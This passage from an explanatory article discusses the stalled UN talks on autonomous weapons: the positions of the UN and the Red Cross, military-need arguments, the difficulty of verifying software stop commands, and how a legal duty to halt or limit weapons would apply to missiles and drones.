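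The United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the compromise a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thorneycroft, was also pleased. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and that restricts the rest. It pointed to a resolution that a committee of the UN General Assembly approved in October, in which 163 states called for negotiations.

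Arguments against tight legal limits rest on military need. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* records the view that the United States may have to build autonomous weapons if its competitors do. War on the Rocks stresses that American forces may have to fight in the Pacific without reliable communications, and the targeting guidance that NDTV describes cites the speed of future warfare. These are good arguments for weapons that can act without a communications link, but weaker arguments against requiring a stop, because built-in limits on area and time work without one.

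Verification is a harder problem for a treaty. An inspector can see whether a drone has an antenna or a gun has an end-stop, but not whether the software will carry out a stop command. A state might also have to demonstrate its stops to rivals, who would learn how to trigger them. Supporters of a treaty can reply that voluntary policies are easy to loosen. The order to rewrite the American directive in 90 days shows how quickly a government can reopen one.

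The experts' wording of any duty to intervene will largely determine which weapons it prohibits. A rule requiring operators to be able to halt a weapon at every moment after launch would prohibit the HARM missile and many torpedoes, which armies and navies are unlikely to give up. Directive 3000.09 avoids this by classing homing missiles as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use them so that the selected target is the only one the seeker is likely to find. A duty to limit, before launch, where and for how long each weapon can operate, and to keep a working stop wherever a link is possible, would leave those missiles legal. It would still have applied to the drone at Zaporizhzhia, which carried no receiver for a recall. The Red Cross's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would most affect software that keeps learning in the field, because its owner could not show that earlier test results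 still apply.
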